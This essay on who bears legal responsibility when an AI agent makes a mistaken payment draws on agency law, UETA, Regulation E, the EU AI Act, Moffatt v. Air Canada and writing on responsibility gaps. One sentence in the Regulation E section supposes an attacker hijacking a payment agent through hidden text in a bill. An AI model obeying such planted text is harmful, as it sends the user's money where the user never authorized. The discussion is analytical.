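Who should keep the full record depends on whose information it contains. Alice was spending her firm's money at work, and the firm has to explain its accounts, so it has good reason to retain the whole chain. The bank may need only a token that names Alice and the sub-agent, as long as its authorization server retains the rest. A private traveller has a stronger claim to keep her activities separate, but she may not be able to keep the record that links them herself. Her agent's operator sees every service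 the agent visits, so hiding identifiers from those services doesn't hide anything from the operator.

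## From who acted to who is responsible

Suppose the auditor has a complete and accurate trail of the €4,800 payment, but the supplier has gone bankrupt and the extra €4,320 cannot be recovered. The auditor can establish attribution, meaning which programs acted and for whom, but that leaves open whether Alice, the firm, the bank, the agent vendor or the model developer should bear the loss. Alice is an obvious candidate because she is the only person named in the final token.

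### Four senses of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), illustrated the word's different meanings with a story about a sea captain. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, but he got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. Doctors thought him sane, and so responsible for his actions, and a court held him legally responsible for the deaths. Hart separated four senses:

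| Sense | Meaning | In the example | What a record can contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Having the duties of a position | Alice should check what she pays, and the firm's administrator should set limits for agents | Who held the position or granted a permission, but usually not the duties |
| Causal | Having brought something about | The sub-agent's request led to the payment | The order of events, and sometimes where the error began |
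| Liability | Owing compensation, or deserving punishment or blame | Somebody has to bear the €4,320 | The facts to which a rule applies, but not the rule |
| Capacity | Being able to understand and control what one does | Alice understands what a payment is | Very little |

Audit records are most useful for establishing causal responsibility. In Hart's story the captain blamed the winter storms, which can cause a shipwreck but can't be held liable for it. Likewise, the sub-agent can be causally responsible for the payment although nobody can sue it. Conversely, an employer may be liable for an accident that an employee caused.

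### From authorization to liability

A short argument seems to lead from the token to Alice's liability:

1. The record shows that Alice authorized the agent.
2. The agent made the payment within its scope.
3. Whoever authorizes an agent answers for what it does within its scope.
4. So Alice answers for the payment.

The argument is tempting because each fact it uses has its own claim in the token: `sub` identifies Alice, `act` identifies the agent, and `scope` lists what the agent may do.

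Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) come close to making this argument in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*. They propose an identity system for AI agents in which one layer cryptographically ties an agent's actions to a human owner, and they claim this layer creates "non-repudiable liability". One threat they want to prevent is an owner disclaiming responsibility for an agent.

A signature can make it hard for Alice to deny that she delegated a task. But she can admit the delegation and still deny that she owes anyone €4,320. Whether she owes it depends on the law and her contract with the firm.

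### Did Alice authorize the agent?

A token can name Alice as its subject even if the firm's administrator approved the assistant for all staff. This matters under the law of agency, which governs how one party can act for another. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) summarizes the US rules. It is not a statute, but courts often follow it. It defines agency as a relationship in which two parties, the principal and the agent, both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

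Under this definition Alice is herself an agent, because she works for the firm and the money is the firm's. If she had chosen the assistant on her own, she would resemble an agent who appoints a subagent and is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. If the firm chose the assistant and told her to use it, the assistant is more like a colleague whom the firm hired, and a clerk isn't ordinarily responsible for a colleague's mistakes. The bank's token could be identical in both cases.

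An agent may appoint a sub-agent only if it has authority to do so. The nested actor claim shows that the assistant passed the task to the payment sub-agent, but not that the firm allowed this.

Shared agents cause a different problem. Suppose the assistant is in a group chat with six clerks. Alice logged in first that morning, so the assistant holds her token. Another clerk, Carla, asks it to pay the supplier, and it pays with Alice's token. Alice authorized the assistant, but she had nothing to do with this payment.

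The supplier might use the same agent to send its invoices. The American Law Institute allows an agent to have several principals, but if they deal with one another, the agent must tell each of them about the others. An on-behalf-of token names one user, so it wouldn't reveal this conflict of interest to the bank.

### Three meanings of "scope"

The €4,800 payment was within the scope of the sub-agent's token, `payments:create`, but the legal test is actual authority. Under the American Law Institute's definition, an agent has actual authority for an act if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it done. If Alice typed 480, a human assistant who paid €4,800 would have exceeded that authority, whatever the token permitted.

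The argument uses "scope" to mean both what the token permits and what the agent has authority to do. The familiar legal rule makes a principal answer for acts within the agent's authority. The agent stayed within its token's scope but may still have exceeded that authority. Staying within the token's scope would be enough to make the principal responsible only under a different rule, in which people answer for everything a token permits.

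Employment law adds a third meaning:

| Sense of "scope" | What determines it | A payment of €4,800 after an instruction to pay €480 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the token | What the authorization server granted | Inside |
| Scope of actual authority | What the principal communicated, as the agent reasonably understood it | Outside |
| Scope of employment | Whether the employee was doing assigned work, or work under the employer's control | Inside, if a human employee made the payment |

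An employer is liable for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) that employees commit within the scope of their employment. An act falls outside that scope only if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. If Alice carelessly sent the supplier's confidential bank details to a stranger while doing her job, the supplier might be able to sue the firm, even though nobody had authorized the disclosure. Alice might be liable too, but the rule gives the supplier a claim against the party more likely to have the money to pay.

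A token's scope is an even poorer guide to anyone's wishes when it comes from a vendor default. Suppose the vendor's installer requests `payments:create` without a limit because this works for every customer, and the firm's administrator accepts the default. Neither Alice nor the firm considered whether an agent should be able to pay €4,800. It is fair to say that the firm adopted the default, especially if it has staff who review such settings, but harder to say this of a private person who clicked through an installation. In both cases the vendor chose to request payments without a limit, but the token identifies only the customer's side.

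### What the bank may believe

The token's scope can still count against the firm under the doctrine of apparent authority. This applies if a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for a principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal communicated. If the firm registered the sub-agent with the bank as a program that makes its payments, the bank can argue that it was entitled to rely on that registration. A private instruction to pay only €480 would not help the firm if the bank never saw it.

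Both conditions make the details of the records important. If the token had a €500 limit, it would be unreasonable to believe that the agent could pay €4,800. And if the bank's server added the actor claim under its own policy, without any act by the firm, the bank's belief came from its own system. An auditor would need to know why the server named the agent, and the token doesn't record that.

Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. When Alice left the firm in September, her scheduled rent agent may have lost any authority it had through her. According to the American Law Institute, losing actual authority doesn't by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably rely on it. If the firm forgot to tell the bank that Alice had left, the firm might have to accept the October payment.

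Such authority binds the firm, because the firm is the principal. The firm would need a separate claim against Alice, perhaps for carelessness at work, to make her bear the loss.

### Software is not a person

All these rules assume that the agent is a person. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, quotes an official comment in the Restatement that "a computer program is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". The comment treats programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them.

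Suppose Ben, the human assistant from an earlier example, had paid €4,800 after the firm told him to pay €480. The firm might have to accept the payment as far as the bank was concerned, but it could try to recover the loss from Ben, because an agent has a duty to follow lawful instructions and stay within actual authority. If the payment sub-agent made the same mistake, the firm would bear the same risk but couldn't recover anything from the sub-agent, which has no money, owes no duties and never agreed to serve anyone. The firm would have to rely on its contract with the vendor, which may well limit what the vendor owes.

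Powell would solve this by changing the software's legal status. He points out that the comment applies to programs "at present" and was apparently written with simple automated programs in mind. He argues that the law should recognise autonomous systems as persons. Failing that, he would accept indirect recognition through a limited liability company that a system controls, an idea he takes from the law professor Shawn Bayern. The actor in the token could then also be the party that owes compensation. But a company without assets or insurance can't pay compensation, and the firm could use one to protect its own money from claims.

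Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue against applying agency law directly to AI agents because they are software. They instead use the law to specify harms that engineering should prevent, such as agents exceeding their authority. For example, the interface through which a service accepts requests can refuse those an agent should not make, as with a €500 limit at the bank. They also want developers to draw on the duties to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest, which they find missing from computer science's account of agents.

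This approach is well suited to preventing the €4,800 payment, but once the money is gone, a court still has to decide who bears the loss.

### Electronic transactions

US law on electronic contracts has treated software as a tool since before language models. The main text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it.

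Section 14 of the Act, reproduced in the Vermont Legislature's *Automated transaction*, lets the parties' "electronic agents" form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did. If the assistant had ordered goods from the supplier's sales program, the firm couldn't escape the contract merely by showing that no human saw the order. According to the Act's official comments, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine, so a person need not have intended this particular order.

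Section 9 separates attribution from its consequences. An electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which can be proved in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure worked. The record's legal effect depends on the circumstances, the parties' agreement and other law. A signed on-behalf-of token could therefore be good evidence of attribution under this section without settling who is liable.

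According to the comments, a person's acts include those of an electronic agent. This is meant to keep courts from attributing a record to a machine instead of to the person "operating or programing" it. In Alice's case, the firm operates the sub-agent but the vendor programmed it, and the comments don't specify which of them the record should be attributed to.

Section 10 deals with mistakes, and the comments give an example much like the extra zero. A buyer wants 100 widgets, but the seller receives an order for 1,000. If the buyer's system altered the number, the Act calls this a change. If the buyer mistyped it, the Act calls it an error. The rules are:

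- If both sides agreed to use a procedure for detecting such problems and only one side followed it, that side can avoid the effect of the wrong record, provided the procedure would have caught the problem.
- An individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent can also avoid its effect if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. She has to report the error promptly, return or destroy what she received as instructed, and have gained no benefit from it.
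- In other cases the contract and the general law of mistake apply.

If Alice typed 4800 into her own firm's assistant, the rule for individuals would not help, because the assistant belongs to her side of the transaction.

South and colleagues compare verifiable delegation to an agreed security procedure. They expect it to reduce disputes about whether an agent acted within its authority. They also expect apparent authority to matter less, because services could check the delegation. This is plausible if the delegation contains the relevant limit, which `payments:create` doesn't.

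### Payment rules

UETA leaves bank transfers largely to other law. A US federal rule called Regulation E limits consumers' losses from unauthorized electronic transfers. To see how it treats delegation, suppose Alice is at home in the United States, using her personal agent to pay a $480 bill from her own account, and the agent pays $4,800.

Under the definition in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority, and the consumer received no benefit from it. The eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* sets out how much she can lose:

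- up to $50 if she notifies the bank within two business days of learning that somebody has lost or stolen her card or other means of access;
- up to $500 if she takes longer;
- potentially an unlimited amount for later transfers, if she fails to report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement that shows it.

A consumer's carelessness doesn't raise these limits. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, gives the example of a consumer who writes her PIN on her card.

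The result is very different if the consumer gave someone access herself. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, if she lets a relative or co-worker make transfers and that person exceeds the authority given, she is "fully liable" until she tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorized. She may therefore owe the full $4,800 if a trusted helper transfers that amount instead of $480, even though she may owe only $50 if she loses a card with the PIN written on it. The law here goes further than the argument about Alice, because it holds the consumer responsible even for transfers outside the authority she gave.

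This rule refers to a "person", so how it applies to software is less clear. If the agent is only a tool, Alice initiated the transfer and it was not unauthorized. If a company operates the agent, she may have given that company access, with the same result. But if an attacker took over the agent through hidden text in a bill, she could argue that the attacker initiated the transfer and obtained access by fraud.

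The token also may not count as an access device. According to the CFPB, the regulation defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access that the consumer may use to initiate transfers. A bearer token might qualify, but a token tied to the agent's key fits the definition less well because Alice can't use it.

Under these rules, Alice can end her liability for a helper's further transfers by telling the bank to stop accepting them. If the token names the agent, the bank can identify and refuse that agent's requests, but if the agent uses her password, the bank may have to block her as well.

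At the conference that Biometric Update covered, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said that legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules. Another panellist, Frances Zelazny of the identity company Prove, objected that cards aren't strongly tied to an identity. The objection also shows that the law can allocate losses without first establishing who made a purchase.

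Because the firm in the main example is not a consumer, its transfers in the United States would generally fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. If the firm and the bank have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith, the firm usually bears the cost of an order that passed the procedure, even if nobody authorized it. An exception applies if the fault lay outside the firm's people and systems.

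Since Alice pays in euros, EU law may be closer to her case. Under the Payment Services Directive of 2015, a bank's record that a payment instrument was used isn't necessarily enough to prove that the payer authorized the payment, though a business can agree to waive this protection.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A tribunal may need to know very little about a program to order its operator to pay. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot answered that travellers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied, but Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. The chatbot had linked to a page that gave the correct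 rule.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and the airline as responsible for everything on the site. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

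The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which required a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness, reasonable reliance and a loss. It did not apply the law of agency or hold the airline strictly liable. South and colleagues take the case as a sign that companies may be liable for what their AI agents do. The case supports that conclusion when a company's program misleads a customer, but it offers much less support for making Alice pay, because the firm is the closest party in her case to Air Canada and other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal.

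The evidence was also simple. Moffatt had a screenshot, and an employee had admitted by email that the chatbot's words were misleading. The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was, and the tribunal did not need to know. When the airline failed to provide evidence of the reduced fare, the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure, reasoning that the airline would have provided a different figure if it had one. A court that takes this approach could count a withheld audit record against the party withholding it.

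### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires logs for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems for screening job applicants or assessing a person's creditworthiness, and AI in certain regulated products. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices is probably not among them. If the firm used an agent to rank job applicants, three articles would matter:

- **Article 12** requires that the system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system works.
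- **Article 19** requires the provider, here the vendor, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
- **Article 26** sets a similar minimum for the deployer, the Act's name for the organisation that uses the system, here the firm. It also requires the firm to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

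These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 12 doesn't generally require a log to name both a user and an agent. It sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Even for these systems, the article doesn't mention the party for whom the system acted.

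The three articles also do not require a delegation chain, an identifier shared between organisations, or a signature that would expose later changes. A firm could comply with them and still be unable to connect its records with another company's. A legal dispute may also begin long after six months have passed.

The articles don't determine who pays compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

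### Liability without intent

Naming both parties is still useful despite these difficulties. Flanagan asks who should be responsible if an agent books a trip that exceeds her budget or buys something she told it not to buy. She expects it to help to know which entities took part, what authority they had and what they did. The actor claim is also evidence in Alice's favour, because it shows that software acted as an intermediary between her and the bank.

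The gaps in the evidence also matter less under strict liability, which makes a party pay without any finding of intent or carelessness. If the law made every firm bear the losses its agents cause, a court would need to know whose agent made the payment, what it did, and how much was lost. The court could get all of this from the audit trail, even if nobody found out whether Alice, hidden text or a lost decimal point produced the extra zero. The cause would matter only if the firm wanted to recover the money from someone else.

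There are good reasons to put the loss on the firm. It chose the agent, benefits from it, and can limit how much the agent spends. It can also insure against mistakes, whereas €4,320 might be more than Alice earns in a month. Some businesses accept such losses without a court order. Desai and Riedl mention a company whose chief executive honoured the wrong prices its AI tools had quoted to customers.

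The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), recommended strict liability for defective consumer software, partly because it gives producers a reason to take more care. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It protects people against injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, so it would not cover the firm's €4,320.

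Under strict liability, it is essential to identify the operator and much less important to identify Alice. If a token's `sub` field identifies an employee and its `act` field identifies a program, the token may also need to name the firm before anyone can use it to seek compensation.

### The nearest human

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how, when a complex automated system fails, the blame can fall on a human operator who had limited control over it. This protects the system's reputation and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish discusses the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, where attention focused on the operators' and pilots' mistakes although the design of the technology had contributed.

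On-behalf-of records could put Alice in this position. The token names only her and the AI agent, which nobody can sue, so an investigator looking for a person to blame will find only Alice. The token doesn't name the administrator who accepted the default scope or the manager who decided that one clerk could supervise two agents. The vendor and the model developer don't appear either, unless someone has put their names in the registration records.

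Asking Alice to approve each payment may make this worse, because every entry will read "approved by Alice" even if she has stopped reading the prompts. The EU AI Act's requirement to assign human oversight could have the same effect if a firm appoints an overseer without enough time or power to intervene. The Act does require the firm to provide the necessary authority and support, so an overseer who lacked them could argue that the firm had not met its obligation.

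Elish's case studies of accidents in aviation and nuclear power show that the pattern occurs, but not how often it will occur with AI agents. Better records could also counter this pattern, since Alice's original message would clear her if it said €480. That would protect her only if the firm kept the message and whoever decides the case looks beyond the token.

### The responsibility gap

A different objection is that there may be nobody to blame, however good the records are. Andreas Matthias made this argument about machines that learn in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). Applied to the payment, it runs as follows:

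1. We can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it.
2. A machine that learns can behave in ways that its makers and operators can't predict or control, even in principle.
3. If the assistant's mistake was of this kind, neither the model developer, the vendor, the firm nor Alice had the necessary knowledge and control.
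4. The assistant itself isn't a suitable object of blame.
5. So nobody is responsible for the mistake.

An audit trail can't close this gap. A perfect record of an unpredictable output doesn't show that anyone could have predicted it.

However, the firm could have prevented the loss without predicting the model's output, by setting a €500 limit at the bank. People often control a danger without predicting each event, for example by fencing in a dog that might bite. If the firm set no limit even though it knew that agents sometimes misread amounts, it can be at fault for that decision. This makes the gap narrower than Matthias's argument suggests, but doesn't remove it, because an agent might do a kind of harm that nobody had thought to limit.

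Strict liability doesn't close the gap either, if the gap concerns moral blame. It can ensure that somebody compensates a victim even when nobody deserves blame. Compensation may be all the firm wants for a lost €4,320, but the relatives of someone who died because of an agent's mistake might want more than money.

### Many hands

Sometimes several people are at fault, but none of them enough to account for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in an article about public officials in 1980, and Nissenbaum later applied it to computing. The €4,800 payment could have had contributions such as these:

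- The model developer knew that the model occasionally misread decimal points.
- The vendor shipped the agent without a default payment limit.
- The administrator accepted the vendor's settings without reading them.
- The bank offered a limit for agents but left it switched off.
- Alice didn't open the invoice.

Each party could say that another should have caught the problem. The law can divide a loss between several parties, but doing so requires evidence of what each of them did. The delegation chain is a poor source of this evidence because it lists only the parties through which authority passed and omits most of those whose decisions made the error possible.

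If the audit trail also included changes to the firm's settings, an auditor could find the administrator's approval and its scope. The vendor's decision to ship the agent without a limit would be harder to find, because the vendor probably made it months before the payment and for thousands of customers. Evidence of that decision would be in design documents, customer complaints and release notes, none of which would contain the payment's trace identifier.
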